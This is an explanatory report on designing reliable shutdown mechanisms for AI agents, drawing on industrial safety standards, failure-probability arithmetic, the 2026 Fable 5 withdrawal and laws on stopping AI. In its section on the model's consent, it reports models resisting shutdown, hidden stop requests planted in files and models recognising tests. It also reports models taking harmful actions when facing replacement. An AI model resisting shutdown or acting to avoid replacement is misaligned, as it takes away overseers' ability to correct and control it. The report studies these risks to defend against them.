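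Both notes can remain after a stop that meets all five conditions, because neither starts any part of the purchasing deployment. Deleting the agent's weights wouldn't remove the notes. The operator can find them by searching every system the agent could write to for entries made with its credentials. A person should then approve, correct or withdraw each instruction before another agent reads it.

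### Whether "off" requires deletion

Someone who hears that an agent is off may expect that the company has destroyed it, and there are good reasons to want that. Nobody can restart a deleted copy by mistake, steal it, or revive it to meet a deadline. If the company keeps a copy and promises to leave it sealed, whether it stays sealed depends on the people who have access to it.

Regulators sometimes order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage app company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had applied face recognition to users' photos without the consent it had promised to ask for, and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos, the face data it had derived without consent, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.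 Switching off the company's servers would not have satisfied the order, because Everalbum would still have had the models. US regulators used the same remedy against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. FTC orders of this kind normally last 20 years, which would keep Everalbum's in force until 2041.

However, deletion destroys evidence. If the purchasing agent has been paying the wrong suppliers, the cause could be a false note in its memory, a faulty adapter or the model itself. An engineer can find the cause by rerunning a bad session in a closed environment and replacing one part at a time, but only if the parts still exist. The finance department also needs the session logs to know which orders to cancel. Deletion doesn't guarantee that the agent is gone either, since someone could restore it from a forgotten backup.

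Preservation might also make models easier to stop. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has publicly released or used significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason is that some Claude models, in fictional tests, took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will reduce such behaviour, but it reports no test of this. Its other reasons are research, the users who value past models and, more speculatively, the possibility that the models' own welfare matters.

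The commitment still stood in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, so retiring a model does not mean deleting it. That page defines a retired model as one that is no longer available and to which requests fail. But Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own retirement dates, so a model that Anthropic has retired may still answer customers there. The Decoder reports that Anthropic usually shuts old models down entirely but made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026.

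Under the five conditions, a deployment can be off while its saved state survives, if nothing can start from that state without a deliberate human act. The operator ensures this by sealing the state, which means encrypting the files, storing the key where no program in the deployment can reach it, requiring two named people to open the seal, and recording each opening. Anyone who needs to examine the agent works on a copy without credentials.

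The operator should still destroy old tokens and keys, caches, and any data the company may not lawfully hold. A company under both a deletion order and an investigation should ask the regulator or court which comes first, especially as a proposed US law would require preserving weights and telemetry. The statement of what is off should also list the sealed copies and name the people who can open them.

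### Lockout

A technician inside a stopped machine is in danger if a colleague starts it. OSHA's standard 1910.147 deals with this through lockout. An authorised employee shuts the machine down, isolates it from its energy sources and puts a padlock on each isolating device, such as a circuit breaker. The employee then releases any stored energy, for instance by lowering a raised load, and verifies that the isolation worked. In tagout, a warning label replaces the padlock. A label can't hold a breaker open, so it protects the technician only if everyone reads and obeys it.

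OSHA doesn't accept push buttons or selector switches as isolating devices, because they act only on the control circuit. A "pause" setting in the scaffold has the same weakness. A "do not re-enable" comment in a settings file is only a tag, and an engineer who runs the usual installation script may never see it.

ISO 14118, the international standard on preventing unexpected start-up, describes the events that can start a stopped machine. The table lists proposed equivalents for the purchasing agent and proposed ways to block them.

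| Cause of an unexpected start | Equivalent for the purchasing agent | Block |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the control system | Faulty software creates new workers | Kubernetes rejects any new pod that belongs to the agent |
| Someone operates a start control at the wrong time | An engineer installs a new version | The installation program refuses while a lock is in place |
| Power returns after a cut | A region recovers from an outage and restarts its programs | The targets stay at zero and the schedules stay disabled |
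| An outside influence, such as gravity or wind | A supplier's email opens a session | The mailbox stays disconnected |

For an AI agent, a lock can be a record in a program outside the deployment, giving the holder's name, the reason, the time and the parts it covers. Kubernetes, the installation program and the credential issuer check the record and don't start or admit the agent if any lock remains or if they can't reach the record. No AI agent should be able to edit the record, including a coding agent that maintains the company's software.

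Several people may need protection at once. Suppose a finance clerk is repairing the accounts database, an engineer is examining a worker and an auditor is copying logs. Each places a lock. When the engineer finishes and removes her own lock, the other two still keep the agent from starting.

OSHA requires the employee who applied a lock to remove it. If that employee is away, the employer may remove the lock, but only after checking that the employee isn't on site and making all reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also ensure that the employee knows the lock has been removed before they resume work. An AI operator needs a similar procedure, because a lock holder may be asleep or may have left the company. A manager impatient to restart the agent shouldn't be able to skip it.

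Removing the last lock only permits a start, like resetting an emergency stop.

### Conditions for a restart

Before anyone orders a restart, staff should understand what caused the fault. Ideally, they can reproduce the fault and show that the repair prevents it. An agent that behaves normally after a restart may still have an intermittent fault. If nobody can find the cause, the company should replace the suspect parts and have a person approve every payment.

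Staff also need to inspect the saved state the agent will use. Restoring a backup from before the fault isn't always safer than cleaning the current files. Knight Capital spread its fault to seven more servers by returning them to an earlier version. An old backup of the purchasing agent could also bring back enabled schedules and credentials that should have stayed revoked.

The backlog is the next danger. After a category 0 stop, the agent's queue holds the 400 tasks that were waiting and the 60 that the stop interrupted. Some of the 60 have already resulted in an order or a payment, so staff should check all 60 against the supplier's and payment company's records.

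The 400 other tasks never started, but some of them probably shouldn't be released. If the agent has been off for three days, employees have probably bought the most urgent parts by phone, some prices have changed, and the fault itself may have created some of the tasks. If each task leads to one payment of $900, releasing them all would commit the company to $360,000.

At the usual rate, the agent would take 200 minutes to pay out the $360,000 backlog. An operator might clear it faster by adding enough workers to run all 400 tasks at once. Each session makes a payment about every 30 minutes, so the agent would pay out the full amount in about half an hour, or $12,000 a minute. The 12-minute stop would then let through $144,000 instead of $21,600.

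Staff don't have to read every task. If the hourly stock check created 320 of the 400, staff can test the check, move those 320 tasks to sealed storage, and then run the check once to add tasks only for what the warehouse needs today. One person can review the remaining 80 in 2 hours 40 minutes, at two minutes each.

Finally, the operator restores access in steps, as in this proposal for the purchasing agent:

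| Step | What runs | Access | Next step when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One worker, on test tasks | Catalogue search only | Every test task gives the expected result |
| 2 | One worker, on reviewed tasks | Orders, each with a person's approval | A full working day passes without a wrong order |
| 3 | One worker, on reviewed tasks | Payments too, each with a person's approval | 60 payments in a row are correct |
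| 4 | All six workers, with schedules enabled one at a time | All five tools, with a cap on payments per minute | The monthly renewal has run correctly |

The 60 payments in step 3 would take one worker about three hours at its usual pace. If one payment in 20 were still wrong, the chance of 60 correct payments in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Rarer faults could easily go undetected, so the cap stays on in step 4.

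Any wrong order or payment sends the agent back to category 0, and staff put the locks back on.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted cybersecurity partners. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the government demanded that Anthropic take down both models and, when Anthropic didn't, imposed export controls.

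The controls required a licence before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee in the United States, could use either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The times below come from Axios, from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and from copies of two service notices in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

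| 12 June, US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to a source at the company |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page reports that it has suspended access |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS reports that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

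Counting from the order, the withdrawal took more than four and a half hours, including the time Anthropic spent talking to officials and deciding how to comply. AWS posted its notice 36 minutes after Anthropic reported the suspension, so customers using the model through AWS couldn't safely rely on Anthropic's notice alone.

Anthropic's other models kept working, and some organisations kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview. Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency learned that it would not get the access it had been promised.

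Some customers' agents also kept running. Cosmic, which hosts agents that manage website content, switched every agent using Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Spiro (2026), in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, says the agents had no downtime, though he is describing his own company's product. Elsewhere, The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that running sessions failed while new requests went to Opus 4.8.

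The US Commerce Department effectively held the lock, but it wasn't clear who there could remove it. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to ask the department who in the administration would decide whether access could return. The answer came in letters signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

Access returned first for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, because the government began with a list of users it trusted. On 26 June, Lutnick cleared more than 100 US institutions to use it in a letter, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but left Fable 5 blocked. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and it was unclear from the letter how Anthropic had addressed the original concern, according to Axios'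 *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier and the tests would have been of little use if Anthropic had deleted the model on 12 June.

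Anthropic and the government never agreed on how serious the fault was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same code. The repair, a new classifier, blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

Perez calls the return "sequenced and conditioned on evidence", which makes it a useful precedent for a restart. The return also came with continuing conditions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls required Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, and that he could reimpose the controls if it did not.

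Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that Fable 5 was working again on AWS on 1 July. Cosmic made the model available to customers the same day, but the agents it had moved to Opus 4.8 stayed there until someone switched them back.

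## How reliable the stop must be

Lockout and a careful restart are of little use if the stop fails when someone orders it. The purchasing agent's stop program may sit unused for a year, while its password expires or an engineer renames the queue it has to close. The agent would keep working normally, so nobody would notice the fault. Industry handles this risk with an integrity requirement, which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

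### Dangerous failures and hidden faults

A failure of the stop is safe if it halts the agent unnecessarily, and dangerous if it prevents the stop from working. In *Functional safety of machine controls*, Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) explain that only dangerous failures count towards the requirement. They assume that half of a component's failures are dangerous when the data don't separate the two types.

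A dangerous failure is worse if nobody knows about it. Suppose the stop program checks every hour that it can log in to the network controls and the queue. If its password expires, the check fails and an engineer gets an alert. If someone renames the queue, the program can still log in, so the check passes, but the command to close the queue does nothing. That fault stays hidden until someone tests the stop or needs it.

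Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks find. Suppose the purchasing agent's stop develops two dangerous faults a year, and the hourly checks find 90% of them. The checks then miss one fault every five years, on average.

A detected fault still leaves the stop unavailable until someone repairs it. If each repair took a day and the agent kept working meanwhile, the detected faults alone would make the stop unavailable about 0.5% of the time. Hauke and colleagues expect a control system to bring the machine to a safe state when it detects a fault. The purchasing agent's operator should likewise block payments until the repair is finished.

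### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

ISO 13849-1, which covers the controls of machines, grades reliability in five performance levels, from a to e. IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, uses four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For safety functions in frequent use, both standards set limits on the average number of dangerous failures per hour.

| Dangerous failures per hour | About one failure in | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
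|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | a | None |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | b | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | e | SIL 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | None | SIL 4 |

The years are averages over many machines, and no single machine will last 1,000 years. If a factory group has 1,000 machines and each machine's stop fails dangerously once in 1,000 years on average, it should expect about one such failure a year.

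ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to reach at least performance level c or SIL 1, according to *ISO13850*, a guide by the switch maker IDEC. Level c is stricter, allowing one dangerous failure every 38 years, while SIL 1 allows one every 11. Hauke and colleagues note that people need an emergency stop when the other safeguards have failed or someone has defeated them. A low requirement may therefore not be enough, even though the stop is a backup.

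Many products exceed the minimum. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* puts the emergency stop on its robot arms at level d. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* lists an emergency stop with 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 4,000 years, which is level e. The purchasing agent's stop, with one hidden fault in five years, would reach only level a, which is too low for a machine's emergency stop.

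A rate per hour is less useful for a stop that someone needs once a year or less. For such a stop, IEC 61508 limits the average probability that it fails when needed. The limit is 0.1 for SIL 1, 0.01 for SIL 2, 0.001 for SIL 3 and 0.0001 for SIL 4.

### The chance that a rarely used stop fails

Some parts fail because nobody uses them. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a hydraulic valve that sticks because it stays in one position while fine dirt settles in its gaps. A proof test operates the stop to reveal such hidden faults. The drill on the live deployment is one such test.

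Let λ be the rate at which hidden dangerous faults arise and *T* the time between proof tests. Assume that λ is constant, that each test reveals every hidden fault, and that staff immediately repair every fault found. The stop then works right after each test. At a time *t* later, the probability that it has a hidden fault is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small.

A real emergency can come at any point between two tests, so the useful figure is the average over the whole interval. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, define it as

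PFD = (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − *e*^(−λ*t*)) d*t* ≈ λ*T*/2,

where PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. The last step follows because the probability climbs in nearly a straight line from zero to λ*T*, and the average height of that line is half its final height.

If the stop develops one hidden fault every five years on average, λ is 0.2 a year. With yearly tests, the probability that the stop fails when needed is about 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.1. Monthly tests reduce it to 0.008 and weekly tests to 0.002. If nobody ever tests the stop, the chance that it is broken after five years is 63%.

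The value of λ has to cover everything the stop depends on. ISO divides emergency stop equipment into input, processing and output. For the purchasing agent, these are the button, the stop program and the controls that the program operates, and a full stop needs all of them to work. If five of these parts each developed one hidden fault in five years, the probability of the stop failing when needed would be about 0.04 with monthly tests, instead of 0.008 for a single part.

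Proof tests also miss some dangerous failures, and *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, adds a term for them. Suppose the monthly test never includes the standby region and therefore misses 10% of the hidden faults. Over three years without a more thorough test, those faults add an average of 0.03 to the probability that the stop fails when needed, nearly four times as much as all the faults the monthly test can find.

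Hauke and colleagues warn that people often neglect manual tests because of idleness, pressure of work or poor organisation, and they recommend automatic tests wherever possible. The purchasing agent's operator could automate a weekly test that blocks a spare network route and checks that nothing gets through, and run the full drill only once a month.

### Adding a second way to stop

A channel is a complete path from the stop order to its effect. Siemens' *Safety Integrated Application Manual* (2014) compares single-channel and two-channel emergency stop circuits. The single-channel circuit has one contactor, a heavy switch that cuts the motor's current, and suits requirements up to SIL 1 or performance level c. The two-channel circuit has two contactors and can reach SIL 3 or performance level e. If one contactor welds shut, the other still cuts the current.

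Suppose the purchasing agent had two independent channels, each with one hidden fault in five years, and staff tested both on the same day each month. The stop would fail only if both channels were broken. The probability of that at time *t* is about (λ*t*)², and its average over the interval, as derived by NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, is

(λ*T*)²/3.

This comes to 0.00009, about one-ninetieth of the figure for one channel. It is slightly higher than 0.008 multiplied by itself, because both channels are most likely to be broken late in the month.

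Real channels are never fully independent. Let β be the fraction of hidden faults that disable both channels at once. The formula in Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, written in the same symbols, is

PFD ≈ (λ*T*)²/3 + βλ*T*/2.

If β is 10%, the first term is still 0.00009 but the second is 0.00083. The total is about 0.0009, and shared faults account for nine tenths of it. Making either channel more reliable in other ways would hardly help. Reducing β to 2% would bring the total down to 0.00026.

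In this example, the second channel makes the stop nine times more reliable despite shared faults, though without those faults the stop would be ten times more reliable still. Hauke and colleagues write that a β of 10% or more removes almost all the benefit of a second channel, which is too pessimistic for this case.

The operator can reduce the effect of shared faults without adding tests by testing one channel at the start of each month and the other in the middle. A shared fault disables both channels, so either test can reveal it, and it stays hidden for half as long. The total falls from 0.0009 to about 0.0005, provided that staff who find a fault in one channel check the other immediately.

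Suppose the purchasing agent needs an emergency stop once every two years. If the stop fails, staff take a day to end the payments some other way, and the company loses all of that day's $2.6 million. The expected annual loss is then $1.3 million times the probability that the stop fails.

| Stop | Chance of failing when needed | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly tests | 0.1 | $130,000 |
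| One channel, monthly tests | 0.008 | $10,800 |
| One channel, weekly tests | 0.002 | $2,500 |
| Two channels, both tested monthly on the same day | 0.0009 | $1,200 |
| Two channels, tested monthly half a month apart | 0.0005 | $600 |

Moving from yearly to monthly tests saves about $119,000 a year, or $10,800 per extra test. Moving from monthly to weekly tests saves only about $200 per extra test, which may not cover the staff's time unless the test is automatic.

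### What two channels can share

The purchasing agent's main channel is the stop program. For payments, a natural second channel is a telephone call from the finance department asking the payment company to freeze the account. The call doesn't depend on the manufacturer's network or Kubernetes, but it stops only payments, so it isn't a second way to turn the agent off. It may still be enough, because ISO 13849-1 sets a level for each safety function separately, so an operator can require a more reliable stop for payments than for emails.

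Two channels that look separate on a diagram often depend on the same service, as in these examples for an AI deployment.

| Shared cause | How it disables both channels | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One identity service | Staff can't log in to either channel while the service is down | Keep an emergency login that works without it |
| One cloud account | The provider suspends the account, or an attacker takes it over | Put one channel in another account, or with another company |
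| One network | No order reaches any control | Give one channel a separate connection |
| One inventory | Both channels miss the same copy of the agent | Have different people compile the lists from different records |
| One software update | The same error breaks both programs | Install it on one channel, test it, and then install it on the other |
| One person | Only she knows the procedure, and she is on a plane | Train and authorise others |

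To find shared causes, the operator can list everything each channel needs to work, including logins, suppliers and people. Anything on both lists is a shared cause. The operator can then run a drill to confirm that the channels are separate, for example by blocking the identity service before giving the stop order.

ISO 13849-1 has a points system for the same purpose. Hauke and colleagues list its eight measures, which include separating the signal paths (15 points) and using different technologies for the two channels (20 points). A design needs 65 of the 100 points, and a partly completed measure earns none. Thirty-five of the points concern contamination, electromagnetic interference and environmental conditions such as heat. These matter little to two programs in a data centre, so an AI operator can use the measures as a checklist but shouldn't rely on the score.

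### Why a failure rate isn't enough for software

The main objection to this arithmetic is that it was built for hardware. Contactors wear out at a roughly predictable rate, and two seldom wear out on the same day. Software doesn't wear out, but any mistake in it is present from the day it is installed and makes every copy fail in the same situation. Running the stop program on two machines therefore protects against a broken machine but not against a mistake in the program, for which β is 100%.

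Hauke and colleagues call these systematic failures. They come from the design, the manufacturing process, the operating methods or the documentation, and only a change to one of these removes them. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines of ordinary software and two or three per 1,000 lines of well-written software. At the lower rate, even a carefully written stop program of 2,000 lines would contain four to six errors, though most might never affect a stop.

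The formulas still apply to faults caused by changes around the stop program, such as expired passwords, renamed queues and new network routes. These faults account for much of what goes wrong with a stop program. They arise over time, much like hardware faults, and the operator can count them. If monthly drills reveal two hidden faults in a year, λ is roughly 2 a year, ten times the figure used above, and the stop has about an 8% chance of failing when needed. Because such faults tend to follow changes, a test straight after each major change is more useful than one on a fixed date.

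Testing more often doesn't protect against a fault that comes and goes, like the one Joshi met, because the stop can pass a test and fail the next day. Only repeated trials reveal such a fault. To be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below 0.1, an operator needs 29 successful trials in a row, rising to 299 for 0.01 and about 3,000 for 0.001. At one drill a month, these would take more than two years, about 25 years and about 250 years.

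An operator can run 3,000 automatic trials on a test copy in a few days, but the copy may lack the fault that matters. Standards therefore don't let a designer claim a high level from test results alone. They also require a written specification, independent review, tests of each part, control over changes, and separation between safety software and everything else. A company that has only calculated a probability of 0.0009 can't claim SIL 3. Hauke and colleagues describe a separation rule that carries over well to AI, which is that no part of the ordinary software may overwrite the safety program's variables or results. For the purchasing agent, this means that neither the scaffold nor any tool may write to the stop program's settings.

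Standards bodies have begun to address AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses AI used inside a safety function, AI used to help develop one, and safety functions without AI that protect equipment controlled by AI. The last is the arrangement proposed here for the purchasing agent. As a technical report, TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. The standards committees have since begun work on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which would include requirements.

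### Triton and attacks on the stop itself

The formula λ*T*/2 assumes that hidden faults arise independently of emergencies. An attacker can break that assumption by disabling the stop before causing the emergency. The chance that the stop fails when needed is then close to 1, even if it passed a test the day before.

The Triton malware, found at the Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was an attack of this type. Each of the plant's safety controllers ran its program on three processors and compared their results. This protected well against a random fault in one processor, but offered little protection against someone who could reprogram the controller, because the new code went to all three. The plant shut down only because a check between the processors failed. The controllers also had a physical key switch that could block new programs, but staff had left it set to allow them.

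According to Universal Robots, the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard, ISO 10218-1, now requires robot makers to carry out a security assessment. If an attack could endanger people, the maker must protect against it, including with measures to prevent unauthorised access to hardware, software and settings.

The stop program for an AI agent needs the same protection. Changing it should require two people and a physical security key, and its login should give no access to anything else. A separate program can compare the installed version with an approved copy every hour, so that tampering becomes a detected fault.

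These measures also protect against AI systems inside the company. A coding agent that maintains the manufacturer's software might delete the stop program's emergency login because it looks unused, which would break the stop just as an attack would.

### Why the stop must not need the model's consent

The easiest stop to implement is a message telling the agent to stop, which works only if the model complies in its next output. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) explains that this matters when an agent can interfere with its own shutdown, because the outcome then depends on the agent's goals as well as on the people switching it off. Its contrasting example is MuZero, a game-playing program that can't affect whether people switch it off, so the outcome depends only on them.

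Thornley proves three theorems about agents with a shutdown button. They suggest that an agent competent enough to be useful will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and that the more an agent values later results, the more it will give up now to do so. The theorems rest on conditions that look harmless, and an agent that violates one of them might leave the button alone. Thornley offers the theorems as a guide to designing agents that leave it alone, but on a first look, no condition was clearly both feasible and helpful to violate.

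In experiments, some models have interfered with shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) found that none of the seven models tested complied with every request to stop.

Even a model that complied with 99% of stop orders would make a poor safety device. Its 1% failure rate would fall within the range for SIL 1, but the failures might be concentrated in emergencies. An operator orders a stop because the agent is malfunctioning, and the fault that causes the wrong payments may also cause the wrong response to the order.

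Relying on consent also makes false stops easy. Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files and search results that agents read while working, and the agents could not check who had sent them. One model stopped in 26 of 32 cases and another in none. The models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably tended to be the easiest to stop with planted ones.

Tests of a model's obedience may also be unreliable if the model can tell it is being tested. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that behaviour which undermines human control is now a major challenge for safety testing, and calls for evaluations that still work when a model recognises them. A stop that doesn't need the model's cooperation avoids this problem, because recognising the test doesn't change the result.

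A simple test of independence is whether the stop would still work if an adversary chose all of the model's outputs. The purchasing agent's stop passes if none of the agent's tools or credentials give it access to the stop program. A monitor would fail if it used the same model as the agent to decide whether to stop the agent, because the two are likely to make the same mistakes.

During a category 1 wind-down, the operator can still ask the agent to finish open orders and leave clear notes, which may save staff hours of work. If the agent ignores the request, the timer outside the deployment ends the wind-down anyway.

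### Setting the requirement by the harm

ISO 13849-1 bases the required level on how serious the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could avoid it. Hauke and colleagues apply this to a guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. It could sever a hand, the operator reaches under the knife all day, and the knife falls too fast to avoid. The required level is therefore e, the strictest.

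An AI operator can similarly ask how bad the worst likely harm is, whether anyone can undo it, how often the agent will need an emergency stop, and what else limits the damage if the stop fails. Perez argues that the law should treat failures of agentic AI as normal, and proposes safeguards for when the stop fails. If the purchasing agent ran for a day without a working stop, the cap of $833 a minute would reduce the loss from $2.6 million to $1.2 million.

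The table lists proposed requirements by severity of harm. The drill intervals assume that each channel develops one hidden fault every five years and that, where there are two channels, 10% of faults affect both. An operator who finds more faults than this should test more often. In every case, the agent must be unable to change the stop, the stop must work without the model's cooperation, and staff must repeat the test after a major change. A robot or a chemical plant must also meet the standards that already apply to it.

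| Worst likely harm if the stop fails | Example | Highest acceptable chance of failing when needed | Ways to stop | Full drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience that staff can undo | An agent that files internal documents | 0.1 | One | Every six months |
| A serious loss of money | The purchasing agent | 0.01 | One full stop, and a separate way to end payments | Monthly |
| Injury to a person, or harm that nobody can undo | The care robot | 0.001 | Two full stops with separate logins, networks and accounts | Monthly for each, half a month apart |
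| Many deaths | An agent that controls a chemical reactor | 0.001 for the AI stop, which must never be the only protection | Two full stops, and safety equipment that works without AI | Monthly for each AI stop, and as the process standards require for the equipment |

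## Stops that depend on other companies and on governments

Each of the five conditions for "off" depends partly on companies that the purchasing agent's operator doesn't control. A monthly drill can show that the manufacturer's own controls work, but it can't ensure that the payment company will answer the phone at 3 a.m. Sometimes the conditions also depend on a government, which can order a stop that the operator didn't request.

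### The parts that other companies control

The manufacturer in the example runs its own copy of the model, but many firms buy a model's answers from a provider instead. Suppose a second, otherwise identical manufacturer does this. It can stop sending requests, but it can't end one that the provider's servers are already processing. The table shows what it needs from other companies.

| Condition | Whose help the operator needs | What they have to do |
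|---|---|---|
| 1. No outside action | The payment company and the other tool owners | Refuse the agent's calls, cancel its tokens, and report anything accepted after the order |
| 2. No execution | The cloud host and the model provider | End the agent's processes and requests, and confirm it |
| 3. No pending trigger | All of them | Cancel stored work, such as an overnight batch of requests, a repeating payment or an automatic retry |
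| 4. Every known replica | The cloud host and the model provider | List all copies and backups, including those that subcontractors hold |
| 5. Deliberate restart | All of them | Keep access closed until a named person reopens it |

Condition 2 is met if the model provider's servers process nothing for this agent. The provider can keep running the model for other customers, because that work is not part of this agent's deployment.

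### What a contract has to promise

An ordinary service contract promises that a service will keep running, so it may contain nothing about stopping one quickly. The following terms are a proposal:

- The contract names the people who may order a stop, and gives them a way to do so at any hour.
- The company refuses the agent's last call within a fixed time of receiving the order.
- It cancels stored work as well as work in progress.
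- It sends a log showing when the last action went through.
- It restores access only when a named person asks.
- It takes part in the operator's drills.
- It warns the operator, as early as the law allows, if it is going to withdraw its own service.

Compensation is a poor substitute for these promises. Suppose the manufacturer's network block fails and the payment company takes four hours to freeze the account. At the usual rate, the agent pays out another $432,000. If the contract offers a 10% credit against a monthly fee of $2,000, the manufacturer gets $200 back. The manufacturer would do better to negotiate for a control its finance staff can operate themselves, such as a freeze button on the payment company's website.

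A stop that needs several companies to keep their promises is also less reliable than any one of them. If four companies each act in time on 99% of stop orders, and their failures are independent, all four will act in time on about 96%. The purchasing agent's stop is allowed to fail at most once in a hundred times, so a stop that needed all four companies would not meet that requirement even if the manufacturer's own controls were perfect. The operator should block everything it can by itself and treat the other companies' help as a second channel.

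The last term in the list covers stops that the customer didn't order. The US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its June 2026 order on Fable 5, according to *License to model* (2026), an account by the law firm HSF Kramer. The purchasing agent's wind-down takes 15 minutes, so a customer told at the start of such a deadline could have finished its open orders with more than an hour left.

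Without a warning, the agent's 60 sessions would lose the model halfway through their tasks. The orders would be as incomplete as after an abrupt cut, but the credentials, queue and schedules would still work. The operator should therefore set the scaffold to start a category 0 stop if the model becomes unavailable, unless someone has approved a replacement in advance. The contract should forbid the provider from changing the agent's model without the operator's agreement. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, likewise advises organisations to plan for a shutdown of the AI tools they depend on.

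### What the law means by stopping

Lawmakers have written their own descriptions of a stop, and none of the five in the table covers all five conditions.

| Text | No outside action | No execution | No pending trigger | Every known replica | Deliberate restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Only if the safe state requires it | The system halts | No provision | No provision | No provision |
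| California's SB 1047, "full shutdown" | No provision | Training and the model stop, but customers' scaffolds may run | No provision | Copies and derivatives that the developer controls | No provision |
| US AI Kill Switch Act, four capabilities | No provision | The model stops answering, and "shut down" has no definition | No provision | No provision | No provision |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No provision | Human supervision, with no defined stop | No provision | No provision | No provision |
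| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | No provision | Suspension or withdrawal after a serious incident | No provision | No provision | No provision |

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers the hospital triage assistant, because it includes sorting emergency patients, but not an agent that buys bearings. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's 2026 amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

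SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, defined a full shutdown as ceasing to train a covered model and ceasing to operate any copies or derivatives the developer controls. It is the only one of the five that deals with copies, and it sensibly would have made developers responsible only for those they control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model's inference (its production of answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down" the technology. "Shut down" presumably means more than stopping inference, which is listed separately, but the bill leaves its meaning to voluntary standards that the government would publish within 180 days.

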